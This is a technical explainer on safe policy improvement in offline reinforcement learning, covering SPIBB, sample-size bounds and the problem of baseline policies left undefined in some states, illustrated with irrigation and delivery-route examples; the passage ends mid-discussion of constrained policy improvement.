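# Safe policy improvement when the baseline policy is only partly defined

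## What is safe policy improvement, and why does it need a baseline policy?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from their results. Given a decision rule already in use and a record of what happened under it, the task is to compute a better rule from that record alone, without trial runs, and to provide a statistical guarantee that the new rule will not do much worse than the old one. The old rule is called the baseline policy, or the behavior policy because it produced the record. It is the standard the new rule must meet, and in most methods it is also the fallback wherever the record has too little data to justify a change. A fallback is useful only if it specifies an action for the current situation, and a baseline written by an engineer may not cover situations the engineer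 didn't anticipate.

The problem arises where experiments are slow, costly or dangerous. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, mention crop management and clinical tests, where a bad update could stay in use for years before anyone knows how a treatment turned out. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) point out in *Deep SPI* that most existing guarantees concern offline, tabular learning, in which the program learns from a fixed record and the possible situations are few enough to list in a table. The definitions below cover only that case.

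### The model, the log and the value of a policy

The standard model is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions and a start state $s_0$. In each step, the agent (the program or person that decides) observes the current state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to the next state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For an irrigation controller, the state might be the soil moisture and the crop's age, the action an amount of water, and the reward the crop's growth minus the cost of the water.

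A policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state. Its value in a state $s$ of a model $M$ is the expected sum of rewards from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}_{M}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty steps ahead counts about 36% as much as the same reward now. Researchers often treat $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 20 steps, as the planning horizon. The performance of a policy, $\rho(\pi,M)$, is its value at the start state. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected sum of rewards if the agent first takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

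Nobody knows the true transition probabilities. The analyst has only the log, a collection of trajectories (sequences of states and actions, with their rewards) that the baseline policy $\pi_b$ generated. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times action $a$ occurs in state $s$ in the log, and $N(s,a,s')$ the number of times $s'$ came next. The estimated model $\hat{M}$ treats the observed frequencies as if they were the probabilities:

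$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

If a state-action pair never occurs in the log, there is no frequency from which to estimate its transitions. The estimated model then disables that action in that state (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*).

Computing the best policy in $\hat{M}$ and deploying it is unreliable. If an action occurs only a few times in the log, its estimated value can be far too high by chance, and an optimizer tends to select such overestimated actions because it looks for the highest estimate. Laroche and colleagues tested this approach on a 5-by-5 grid where the agent moves in its chosen direction only 75% of the time. They generated the logs with a baseline whose performance was 0.4, while the best possible policy reaches 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions with fresh logs, the plain optimizer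 beat the baseline on average, but fairly often it learned a catastrophic policy. This happened at times even with very large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they still appeared only once or twice.

### The safety criterion

Safe policy improvement asks for something more modest than the best policy. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the criterion in its usual form. The method must return a policy $\pi'$ for which

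$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi', M^{*}) \;\ge\; \rho(\pi_b, M^{*}) - \zeta\big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

Here $M^{*}$ is the true environment, $\zeta$ (zeta) is the loss of performance that the user will tolerate, and $\delta$ (delta) is the highest acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. Some chance of failure must be allowed because the log is a random sample, and an unlucky sample can mislead any method. If $\zeta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and the baseline's performance is 0.4, the method must have at least a 90% probability of returning a policy whose performance is at least 0.3.

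The baseline always meets the criterion, since it performs as well as itself. Returning it unchanged is therefore a valid answer, and the difficulty is finding a different policy that also meets the criterion.

In this literature, a policy is "safe" if it is not much worse than the baseline, even if it causes accidents. Galesloot and colleagues state that the standard method gives an approximate guarantee of improvement over a policy assumed to be safe, but no bound on the actual safety of the result. If the irrigation baseline floods the field once a season, a new policy that floods it just as often can pass. The criterion also compares averages, so a policy that causes a rare disaster can pass if its ordinary gains make up for the damage.

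### What a method has to know about the baseline

The criterion uses only one number from the baseline, its performance. One family of methods needs little more than that number. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user set a performance floor and a confidence level. In their experiments, the floor was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the log to search for one candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the test yields a high-confidence lower bound on the candidate's performance that reaches the floor, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the operator keeps using the old policy.

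The test has to judge one policy by trajectories that another policy generated. It does so by importance sampling, which multiplies the return of each logged trajectory by the weight

$$\prod_{t} \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

so that a trajectory counts double if the new policy's action probabilities along it multiply to twice the baseline's. Laroche and colleagues describe such methods as assuming knowledge of the baseline's performance instead of the baseline. That is a little too strong, because the baseline's probabilities stand in the denominator. But the test needs them only for the actions in the log, at the states in the log, and whoever records the log can record these numbers with it. One version of the algorithm does need more. To avoid overfitting when data are few, it searches only among mixtures of a new policy with the initial one, and a mixture requires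 the initial policy's probabilities wherever the agent goes.

This approach needs a lot of data. The weights are products over all the steps of a trajectory, and they vary enormously when trajectories are long. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the horizon. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the most cautious version of the algorithm never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but safely improved it with 900. Versions with stronger statistical assumptions needed fewer trajectories. In that experiment, Thomas and colleagues found that every version accepted a bad policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, although the setting allowed 5%.

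The other family needs the baseline's action probabilities themselves. Laroche and colleagues, whose method belongs to this family, call this the more natural assumption because the aim is to improve an existing policy. This seems right for software, but it is less convincing when the baseline is a person. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) object in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* that nobody can expect to know the functional form of a doctor's behavior. In such cases one can estimate the probabilities from the log, as Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) do in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*.

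### One improvement step, worked through

One direct approach is to search for the policy whose gain over the baseline is largest in the worst environment compatible with the log. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proved in 2016 that this problem is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an efficient exact algorithm. Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), forbids every change to the baseline for which the log contains too little evidence, rather than searching for the optimum.

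The user chooses a count threshold $N_{\wedge}$. Every state-action pair with $N(s,a) < N_{\wedge}$ becomes a bootstrapped pair, and on these pairs the new policy copies the baseline's probability. Whatever probability is left in a state goes in one piece to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value. Write $B(s)$ for the bootstrapped actions in state $s$, and $a^{*}$ for the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$ among the others. The new policy then has

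$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{for each } a \text{ in } B(s), \qquad \pi'(a^{*} \mid s) = 1 - \sum_{b \in B(s)} \pi_b(b \mid s)$$

and gives every remaining action a probability of zero.

The algorithm starts from the baseline and applies this rule in every state. It then evaluates the resulting policy in the estimated model and applies the rule again with the new action values. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing. The set of bootstrapped pairs stays the same because it depends only on the counts.

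In an example with invented numbers, the irrigation controller can choose among three actions in the state "dry soil". The log contains 100 visits to this state, and the threshold is 10.

| Action | Count in the log | Baseline probability | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No water | 4 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.05 (copied) |
| Light watering | 58 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Heavy watering | 38 | 0.35 | 3.0 | 0.95 |

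"No water" has the highest estimate, but it comes from four occasions, and perhaps it rained after three of them. A plain optimizer would stop watering dry soil. SPIBB marks the pair as bootstrapped and leaves its probability at 0.05. The other 0.95 goes to heavy watering, the better of the two actions with enough observations. At the current estimates, the value of the state rises from $0.05 \times 5 + 0.60 \times 2 + 0.35 \times 3 = 2.5$ to $0.05 \times 5 + 0.95 \times 3 = 3.1$.

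The algorithm then re-evaluates the policy. The action values shift because the first pass also changed the policy in other states. Suppose light watering now has a value of 3.4, because it tends to lead to states where the policy has improved, and heavy watering has a value of 3.2. The second pass moves the whole 0.95 to light watering and again leaves 0.05 on "no water". Laroche and colleagues prove that this process converges to the policy that performs best in the estimated model among those that copy the baseline on the bootstrapped pairs.

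They also tried a looser variant that lets the new policy give a bootstrapped action less probability than the baseline does, but never more. If "no water" had an estimated value of 1.0 instead of 5.0, the variant would drop the action, while SPIBB would keep its probability at 0.05. The variant did better in most of their experiments and was, if anything, safer, but their proven guarantee for SPIBB does not extend to it.

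### How many observations are enough

The threshold sets the amount of evidence that a change requires. Without a fallback, the condition is severe. From the work of Petrik and his co-authors it follows that the best policy in the estimated model meets the criterion if every pair in the model satisfies

$$N(s,a) \;\ge\; \frac{8V_{\max}^{2}}{\zeta^{2}(1-\gamma)^{2}} \log \frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

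where $V_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the absolute value of the return and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. A single action that the baseline avoids is enough to break the condition. SPIBB instead bootstraps the pairs that miss the threshold, and Laroche and colleagues prove that its policy $\pi'$ then meets the criterion with

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\wedge}}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\rho(\pi',\hat{M}) - \rho(\pi_b,\hat{M})\big)$$

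The first term falls with the square root of the threshold, so four times as many observations halve it. The bracket is the gain that the new policy shows in the estimated model, and nobody knows it before the run. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, set it to zero to be on the safe side and solve for the threshold:

$$N_{\wedge}^{\text{SPIBB}} = \frac{32V_{\max}^{2}}{\zeta^{2}(1-\gamma)^{2}}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

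Because $2^{|S|}$ is inside a logarithm, this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. The exponent comes from a bound on the error of an estimated probability distribution. It should be the number of next states that an action can lead to, but without further knowledge we have to assume that it can lead to any state, so the exponent is $|S|$.

Wienhöft and colleagues get rid of the exponent by describing the same environment differently. They replace a transition with many possible successors by a chain of two-way choices that pass through auxiliary states. Suppose an action leads to three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first choice is between the first state and "one of the others", at 0.5 each, and the second divides the others 0.6 to 0.4. Every outcome keeps its probability and every policy keeps its value. No pair now has more than two successors.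 The price is a larger number of states, up to $|S|^{2}|A|$, but this number enters only through the logarithm:

$$N_{\wedge}^{\text{2s}} = \frac{32V_{\max}^{2}}{\zeta^{2}(1-\gamma)^{2}}\log\frac{8|S|^{2}|A|^{2}}{\delta}$$

The chain is used only in the proof, and the algorithm still runs on the original log. The new threshold is lower than the old one whenever $2^{|S|} > 4|S||A|$. With four actions, this holds for seven or more states.

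For four actions, $V_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\zeta = \delta = 0.1$, the two formulas work out as follows.

| Number of states | Observations per pair, SPIBB formula | Observations per pair, two-successor formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues state a factor of 10 at around 100 states, but their printed formulas give a factor of about 5. They also derive an even lower threshold from the beta distribution. It has no closed formula, so a computer has to search for it, and Engelen and colleagues called the corresponding bound on $\zeta$ the best known as of 2025. Even with this threshold, a problem with 100 states requires more than 10 million observations of each pair, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible.

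Practitioners therefore treat the threshold as a setting to tune. Laroche and colleagues mostly report results for thresholds between 5 and 20, which are too small for the bound to guarantee anything useful. On the 25-state grid, with a threshold of 20 and $\delta = 0.1$, the first term of the formula for $\zeta$ is about 126, while every value on that grid lies between 0 and 1. The case for small thresholds is empirical. SPIBB's average performance over the worst 1% of runs on the grid did not fall below the baseline, except slightly when a low threshold was combined with a log of only ten trajectories. Higher thresholds made SPIBB more cautious and slower to improve.

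The tighter bounds are still of some use. Wienhöft and colleagues took a typical small threshold, computed the loss that the old formula allows at that threshold, and then found the lower threshold that each of their own bounds permits for the same loss. With the lowest of these thresholds, SPIBB began to improve on the grid's baseline with logs about half as large.

### Where the baseline's probabilities enter

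With thresholds this far below the theoretical ones, copying the baseline is the user's main protection. The SPIBB update does not need the baseline's probabilities in a state only if every action there has reached the threshold, because it then has the full probability of 1 to distribute. If even one action is bootstrapped, it needs them. In a state that never appears in the log, all counts are zero, so the new policy copies the baseline's probability for every action. The looser variant uses the same probabilities as upper limits.

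Other methods consult the baseline at a different time. The method of Sharma and colleagues changes the policy only where an action has enough observations and appears at least as good as the baseline's average choice. Its bounds do not grow with the number of states or actions, and it needs no access to the baseline during training. In all other states, however, it defers to the baseline, so the doctor, or whatever else serves as the baseline, must choose the action. When the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues returns "No Solution Found", the baseline must choose the action in every state.

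Laroche and colleagues define a policy as a function that assigns a probability distribution over actions to every state. The baseline is a policy, so by definition it must cover every state. If $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ is undefined for a bootstrapped state-action pair, the update rule leaves $\pi'(a \mid s)$ undefined too.

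## What does it mean for a baseline policy to be only partly defined?

A baseline policy is partly defined if it gives action probabilities in some states but not others. Work on safe policy improvement rarely mentions this possibility. The clearest statement of it, and perhaps the only explicit one, is one paragraph in Simão's doctoral thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Delft University of Technology, 2023).

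The paragraph comes from a case study on a simulated steel plant that melts scrap metal in batches. A ladle carries each batch through stations for melting, decarburization, refining and casting, and the plant has to cast similar batches one after another. Treatment times vary at random, so the timing of each launch affects how long ladles and machines stand idle. The simulator's built-in rule launched the next ladle according to the time since the last launch. With this rule as the baseline, SPIBB found policies with a better yield and less idle time.

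The case study also exposed a problem that the algorithms do not address. A hand-designed baseline may assign actions only to the states that can occur while it is in control, because the designer puts effort only into relevant states. A minor deviation can then take the agent to a state where the expected behavior is unknown. Simão does not formally define the problem or count the states without an assigned action in the steel plant, and the thesis defines a policy in the usual way, as a function on all states. For future projects, Simão advises practitioners to model their problem as a Markov decision process early, so that the designer can write the rule on the states that the algorithm will use later, and to consider baselines that try a wider range of actions. Nobody seems to have treated the problem at length, so one has to deduce most of its consequences from definitions published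 for other purposes.

### Covered states and completions

Let $C \subseteq S$ be the set of covered states. A partly defined policy is a partial function that assigns a probability distribution over actions to each state in $C$ and has no value elsewhere. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, similarly define planning policies as partial functions from states to applicable actions. States where the episode ends need no action, and it is convenient to count them as covered.

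A completion is any rule $c$ that supplies actions in the uncovered states. Together with the baseline it gives an ordinary policy:

$$\pi_b^{c}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases}\pi_b(a \mid s) & \text{if } s \in C\\ c(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One uncovered state with two possible actions is enough to allow infinitely many completions, since the two can share the probability in any proportion.

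A missing probability is different from a probability of zero. A zero in a covered state means the baseline never takes that action, and SPIBB can copy it, whereas an uncovered state has no probabilities to copy. If software stores the policy in a table initialized to zeros, missing probabilities look the same as real zeros. In an unvisited, uncovered state, SPIBB would then copy a row of zeros, which is not a probability distribution because it doesn't sum to 1.

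The number of states a designer leaves out depends on how the rule is written. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. One of Simão's test problems has 8 machines, each either working or not, and therefore 256 states. With 20 machines it would have more than a million, too many to list by hand. Designers instead write conditions such as "if the soil is dry and the crop is young, water lightly", and they tend to skip combinations that seem impossible or unimportant. Adding a final clause such as "otherwise do nothing" makes the policy fully defined, although the designer may never have thought about most of the states it covers.

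### Closed policies

A gap matters to the baseline itself only if the baseline can reach it. To find the reachable set $R$, we start with the start state and add every state to which an action in the baseline's support can lead. We repeat this from each newly added covered state until there are no new states to add. Researchers in probabilistic planning call $R$ the envelope of the policy. *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024) defines a policy as closed if every state it can reach from the start is either a goal or a state for which the policy is defined. If final states count as covered, this means that $R$ lies inside $C$. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) calls a policy "open" if it is not closed.

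This test doesn't depend on how likely a transition is, so one that happens once in a million steps makes a policy open just as one that happens every time does.

Planners routinely use partly defined policies. According to *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012), when the start state is known, the aim is an optimal policy defined for every state it can reach from there, but not necessarily for others. Leaving those other states undefined saves a great deal of computation. Schmalz and Jain study algorithms that search for a policy guaranteed to avoid a set of fail states. In the best case, their new algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of states that the smallest such policy can reach, however large the rest of the state space is.

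A planner can safely leave out the other states because it has a model of the environment and can check that its policy is closed. The designer of a launching rule and the analyst who receives the log usually have no such model. Trajectories can prove that the baseline is open, if one of them enters an uncovered state, but they can't prove that it is closed, however many there are. An exit is a trajectory's first arrival in an uncovered state. If $n$ independent trajectories contain no exit, the probability of an exit per trajectory is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because at $3/n$ a log without exits would occur only about 5% of the time. For 10,000 trajectories, this bound is 0.0003.

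The estimated model doesn't help determine whether the baseline is closed in the real environment. Its transitions lead only to states that occur in the log, and each of those states has a logged action unless the episode ended or the recording stopped there. A baseline estimated from the log is therefore closed in the estimated model almost by construction.

### An example with two routes

A lot can depend on a rare exit, as an invented example shows. A delivery vehicle can take a long route, a short route or a road it has never used. The short route is blocked once in a hundred trips, but it is still better on average as long as the vehicle behaves sensibly when that happens. The blocked position is the state $u$, and the unused road leads to the state $v$. The baseline covers neither state.

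| State | Action | Baseline probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Long | 0.99 | Ends with reward 8 |
| Start | Short | 0.01 | Ends with reward 10 with probability 0.99, otherwise leads to $u$ |
| Start | Untried | 0 | Leads to $v$ |
| $u$ | Wait | None given | Ends with reward 0 |
| $u$ | Push | None given | Ends with reward −1000 |

Trips are short, so the example needs no discounting. Let $w$ be the value at $u$ under some completion. The baseline's value at the start is then

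$$0.99 \times 8 + 0.01 \times (0.99 \times 10 + 0.01\,w) = 8.019 + 0.0001\,w$$

If the vehicle pushes with probability $p$ under the completion, then $w = -1000p$. The baseline has a value of 8.019 if the vehicle always waits and 7.919 if it always pushes.

### Three reasons why an action may be missing

Three situations can leave an algorithm without a baseline action in some state, and different quantities are missing in each. This division is deduced from the definitions above and doesn't come from Simão.

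| Situation | Baseline's value at the start | Baseline's value in the state |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline has no rule there and never goes there | Definite | Depends on the completion |
| The baseline has no rule there because its designer wrongly thought the state unreachable | Depends on the completion | Depends on the completion |
| The baseline has a rule there, but only the log is available and the state is not in it | Definite, but the analyst must estimate it | Definite, but unknown |

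**The baseline never reaches the undefined state.** State $v$ is an example. If the designer had also written a rule for $u$, the baseline would be closed, so its trajectories would never leave the covered states. All completions agree on those states, so they would produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities, and therefore the same value at the start. The same argument applies from any other state in $R$. The usual safety criterion compares performance only at the start state, so it keeps a precise meaning when the baseline is closed.

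A closed baseline has no value in the uncovered states, and it may also lack values for some actions in covered states. The value of "untried" at the start equals the value at $v$, which the baseline does not determine. Simão's paragraph describes this situation, since it equates the states that have actions with the states reachable under the baseline. The baseline is sound when followed exactly, but problems arise when a new policy departs from it.

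**The designer was mistaken.** Suppose the designer of the delivery rule believed that the short route is never blocked and therefore wrote nothing for $u$. The baseline is now open, and even its own performance depends on what happens after the rules run out. In general, the value of a completed baseline splits into two parts:

$$\rho(\pi_b^{c}, M) = G + \sum_{u \notin C} d(u)\, V_M^{\pi_b^{c}}(u)$$

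Here $G$ is the expected discounted reward before any exit, and $d(u)$ is the probability of exiting at $u$, discounted by the time it takes to get there. In the example, $G$ is 8.019 and $d(u)$ is 0.0001. The values of two completions differ by at most the probability of an exit times the range of possible values in the uncovered states. This bound is 0.1 in the example.

A difference of this size can decide whether a new policy counts as an improvement. A policy that always takes the long route is worth exactly 8. With a tolerance of $\zeta = 0$, it meets the baseline's standard if $8 \ge 8.019 + 0.0001\,w$, which means $w \le -190$. So it is at least as good as a baseline that pushes at least 19% of the time in $u$, and worse than one that pushes less often. The new policy's value is already known, so settling the question requires more information about the baseline.

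When a controller reaches a state for which it has no rule, the last command may stay in force, the program may crash, or a person may take over. Whatever happens acts as a completion, so the system as operated has a definite performance even if the written rule does not. The log reflects that performance, but it may contain very little evidence about the exit. In 10,000 trips, the expected number of visits to $u$ is one, and about 37% of such logs would contain none. A single visit that ended in a push would lower the average reward in the log by about 0.1.

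Research on shielding has a similar gap. A shield is a filter that forbids actions whose estimated risk is too high, and in some states it may forbid every action. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call these stuck states. They prove a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but only under the assumption that the system encounters no stuck states. They also suggest estimating before deployment how often stuck states would occur, which would be sensible for uncovered states too. However, the shield has rejected every action in a stuck state as too risky, whereas the designer may not have judged any of the actions in an uncovered state.

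**Only the log is available.** A doctor may know what to do with a rare combination of symptoms even if no patient in the records had it. The baseline is defined in that state, and its value is defined in every state, but the analyst doesn't know the action probabilities. Estimating them by relative frequency, $N(s,a)/N(s)$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, gives zero divided by zero in an unvisited state. The method in Simão's thesis assigns equal probabilities to all actions in such states, which is one possible way to complete the estimated baseline.

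This differs in practice from a true gap because the answer exists and someone could find it. The analyst could ask the doctor, or wait for more records if the doctor's patients can reach the state. But the analyst could never learn from records alone what the doctor would do in a state that the doctor's treatment never leads to.

An estimated baseline can be defined at a state and still be unreliable there. If the state occurs only once in the log, the recorded action has a relative frequency of 1, so the estimated baseline always chooses that action, even if the doctor chooses it only half the time.

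### When the criterion applies to every state

Some definitions of improvement ask for more than performance at the start. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, present Soft-SPIBB, a method that replaces SPIBB's all-or-nothing threshold by a budget for changes in each state. They measure performance at the initial state, as others do. Yet they define a policy improvement by the condition

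$$V_M^{\pi'}(s) \ge V_M^{\pi_b}(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in S$$

and both of their bounds on the loss also apply in every state. With a partly defined baseline, this condition cannot be stated. At $v$ in the example, the right-hand side has no value until someone chooses a completion, so the inequality is neither true nor false. This is so even for a closed baseline, whose performance at the start is beyond dispute.

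Their constraint on the new policy has the same difficulty. In every state, it must satisfy

$$\sum_{a \in A} e(s,a)\,\lvert \pi'(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\rvert \le \epsilon$$

where $e(s,a)$ bounds the estimation error for the pair and $\epsilon$ is the budget. Suppose that two actions each have an error bound of 0.5 and the budget is 0.1. Moving a probability $m$ from one action to the other costs $0.5m + 0.5m = m$, so the new policy may move at most 0.1. The error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. For a pair that never occurs in the log it is infinite, and the new policy must then match the baseline exactly. An unvisited state therefore allows no departure from the baseline at all, and if the state is also uncovered, there is nothing to match. Nadjahi and colleagues show that SPIBB is a special case of their method, with an infinite error bound on every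 bootstrapped pair and $\epsilon/2$ on the rest. The two methods thus require the baseline in unvisited states for the same reason.

One could restrict the definition to require an improvement in every state of the reachable set $R$. For a closed baseline, all the values in that condition exist. But their first bound would not automatically carry over. It assumes that in every state of the estimated model, the new policy's actions are, on average, at least as good as the baseline's. This comparison uses the baseline's value in each state an action may lead to, and that value may be missing if the state is uncovered.

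### Controllers with memory

The definitions so far assume that the baseline's choice depends only on the current state. The steel plant's launching rule doesn't fit this assumption if the state consists of the ladles' positions, because the rule depends on the time since the last launch, which the positions don't determine. SPIBB requires the baseline and the new policy to use the same states, so this time has to be added to the state. Simão notes that this can enlarge the state space considerably, even though the new policy may not need the information. If the time can take 60 values, there are up to 60 times as many states, and the counts for all of them have to come from the same log.

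Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, treat baselines with memory more generally. In their setting, the agent receives an observation $z$ that may not reveal the whole state. The baseline is a finite-state controller, which has a finite set of memory nodes and begins in a fixed one. At each step it uses two functions:

$$a \sim \psi(\cdot \mid n, z), \qquad n' = \eta(n, z, a)$$

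The action rule $\psi$ draws an action from a distribution that depends on the current node $n$ and the observation. The update rule $\eta$ then determines the next node $n'$. For their finite model, Simão and colleagues assume that every history beyond a certain length is equivalent to some shorter one. Each pair of a memory node and an observation can then serve as a state of an ordinary Markov decision process. The log records both the node and the observation, and SPIBB counts how often each action occurs at each pair. The new controller keeps the old nodes and update rule and changes only the action rule.

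If a baseline policy has memory, it may define an action for some pairs of memory node and observation but not for others. Suppose an irrigation controller's memory node records whether it watered yesterday, and its sensor detects whether the soil is dry. Its designer wrote rules for dry soil after a day without watering and for wet soil after a day with watering, but not for dry soil after a day with watering, because that seemed impossible. Then a pipe breaks, and the soil stays dry after watering. The controller has encountered this memory node and this observation many times separately, but it has no action for the two together.

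The number of node-observation pairs grows quickly with the length of the memory. With $|Z|$ possible observations, a controller that remembers up to $k$ observations may need $(|Z|+1)^k$ nodes. For 10 possible observations and a memory of two, that is 121 nodes and 1,210 pairs. Many of these pairs may never occur, but a designer who thinks in terms of the 10 observations can easily overlook some of the pairs that do occur.

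Simão and colleagues define both functions for every combination of inputs, so their controllers have no gaps. In a hand-written controller, the update rule can also have gaps. If the irrigation baseline never waters heavily at a certain pair, its designer had no reason to specify which node follows heavy watering there. A new controller that waters heavily at that pair would have no next memory node, so its later actions would be undefined even if the action rule covered every pair.

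## How can a small change of policy lead into states the baseline does not cover?

A closed baseline keeps the agent inside the covered states as long as the agent follows it exactly, from the usual start state and in the usual environment. If the baseline is replaced or the conditions change, the agent can leave those states in four ways. The new policy may take an action that the baseline never takes. It may frequently take an action that the baseline rarely takes. The agent may accidentally carry out a different action from the one its policy chose. The start state or the environment may differ from the one in the log.

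*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list of reasons why an agent meets states missing from its log: actions outside the baseline's support, chance (in the start state or the transitions), and perturbations such as wind or human interference. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) adds environments whose behavior changes over time. Both lists concern states missing from the log, which the baseline may still cover. In both lists, a rare transition counts as chance even if the new policy has made it more frequent.

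### Actions the baseline never takes

In the delivery example, a new policy that takes the untried road reaches the uncovered state $v$ on its first trip. The log contains no trips on that road, so we can't use it to predict this.

SPIBB never takes the road because it copies the baseline's zero probability for that action, but some other methods can choose unsupported actions. Mao and colleagues trace this to overestimated action values, which also cause a plain optimizer to choose badly when an action is rare in the log.

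For a closed baseline, forbidding unsupported actions is enough to keep the new policy closed too. If the new policy uses only the baseline's supported actions in every covered state, it can reach only states that the baseline can reach, however far it shifts the probabilities among those actions. With an open baseline, the size of the shift matters.

### Rare actions that become frequent

The delivery baseline takes the short route on 1% of trips and exits at the blocked position $u$ once in 10,000 trips. A new policy that always takes the short route exits there once in 100 trips. It uses only actions that the baseline also takes, and it changes the action probabilities in only one state.

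An analyst with a log of 1,000 trips will probably see no sign of danger. The probability that none of them reached $u$ is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 0.905. In such a log, every short trip ended with a reward of 10, so the estimated model values "short" at 10 and "long" at 8. The true value of "short" is

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01\,w = 9.9 + 0.01\,w$$

where $w$ is again the value at $u$. The baseline is worth $8.019 + 0.0001\,w$, so the new policy is better only if $w$ is above −190. A log without a visit to $u$ contains no information about $w$.

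| What the vehicle does in $u$ | $w$ | Baseline | Always "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 0 | 8.019 | 9.9 |
| Pushes 19% of the time | −190 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Pushes half the time | −500 | 7.969 | 4.9 |
| Always pushes | −1000 | 7.919 | −0.1 |

From the first row to the last, the baseline loses 0.1 and the new policy loses 10. The user of the new policy therefore has to consider what happens in $u$, which the designer could ignore.

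A count threshold gives limited protection here. With a threshold of 10, about 54% of logs of this length contain enough short trips for SPIBB to change the probability of "short". If none of those trips met a blockage, SPIBB moves all the probability to "short". The spread of the observed rewards doesn't help either, because ten rewards of exactly 10 have a standard deviation of zero, while the true standard deviation is about 100 if the vehicle always pushes. The analyst would need about 30,000 trips under the baseline for a 95% chance of seeing even one blockage.

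Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, discuss the general problem using the ratio of how often a policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. In the delivery example, the ratio is 100 for the actions in $u$ if the new policy always takes the short route, and infinite for those in $v$ if it takes the untried road. Much of the theory of learning from logs assumes concentrability, which means that this ratio has an upper limit that holds for every possible policy. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for data such as medical records, where physicians may rarely or never have made certain bad decisions for some conditions.

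Liu and colleagues also ran several algorithms on small test problems with rare transitions, 100 times for each log size. Some algorithms succeeded less often as the log grew. In the larger logs the rare transitions began to appear, but too few times for a reliable estimate, and the algorithms relied on them anyway. Only very large logs corrected the error. SPIBB also failed in this way when it had to estimate the baseline from the log, though Liu and colleagues note that it doesn't have this weakness if the baseline is known.

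An uncovered state, however, has no known baseline. Suppose the vehicle as operated pushes half the time in $u$, and the log contains ten short trips, of which one met a blockage and ended in a wait. A baseline estimated from this log would always wait in $u$. The average reward of the ten trips is 9, so "short" still looks better than "long", although the true value of "short" is 4.9. Here, seeing the rare event has made the analyst more confident, but the estimate is still poor.

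One response is to limit how much the new policy may amplify a rare action. Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus (2018), in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, studied how far a new policy can fall below the baseline because of errors in the estimated action values. In their simplified model, each action's contribution to the variance of this shortfall is proportional to

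$$\frac{(\pi'(a \mid s)-\pi_b(a \mid s))^2}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}$$

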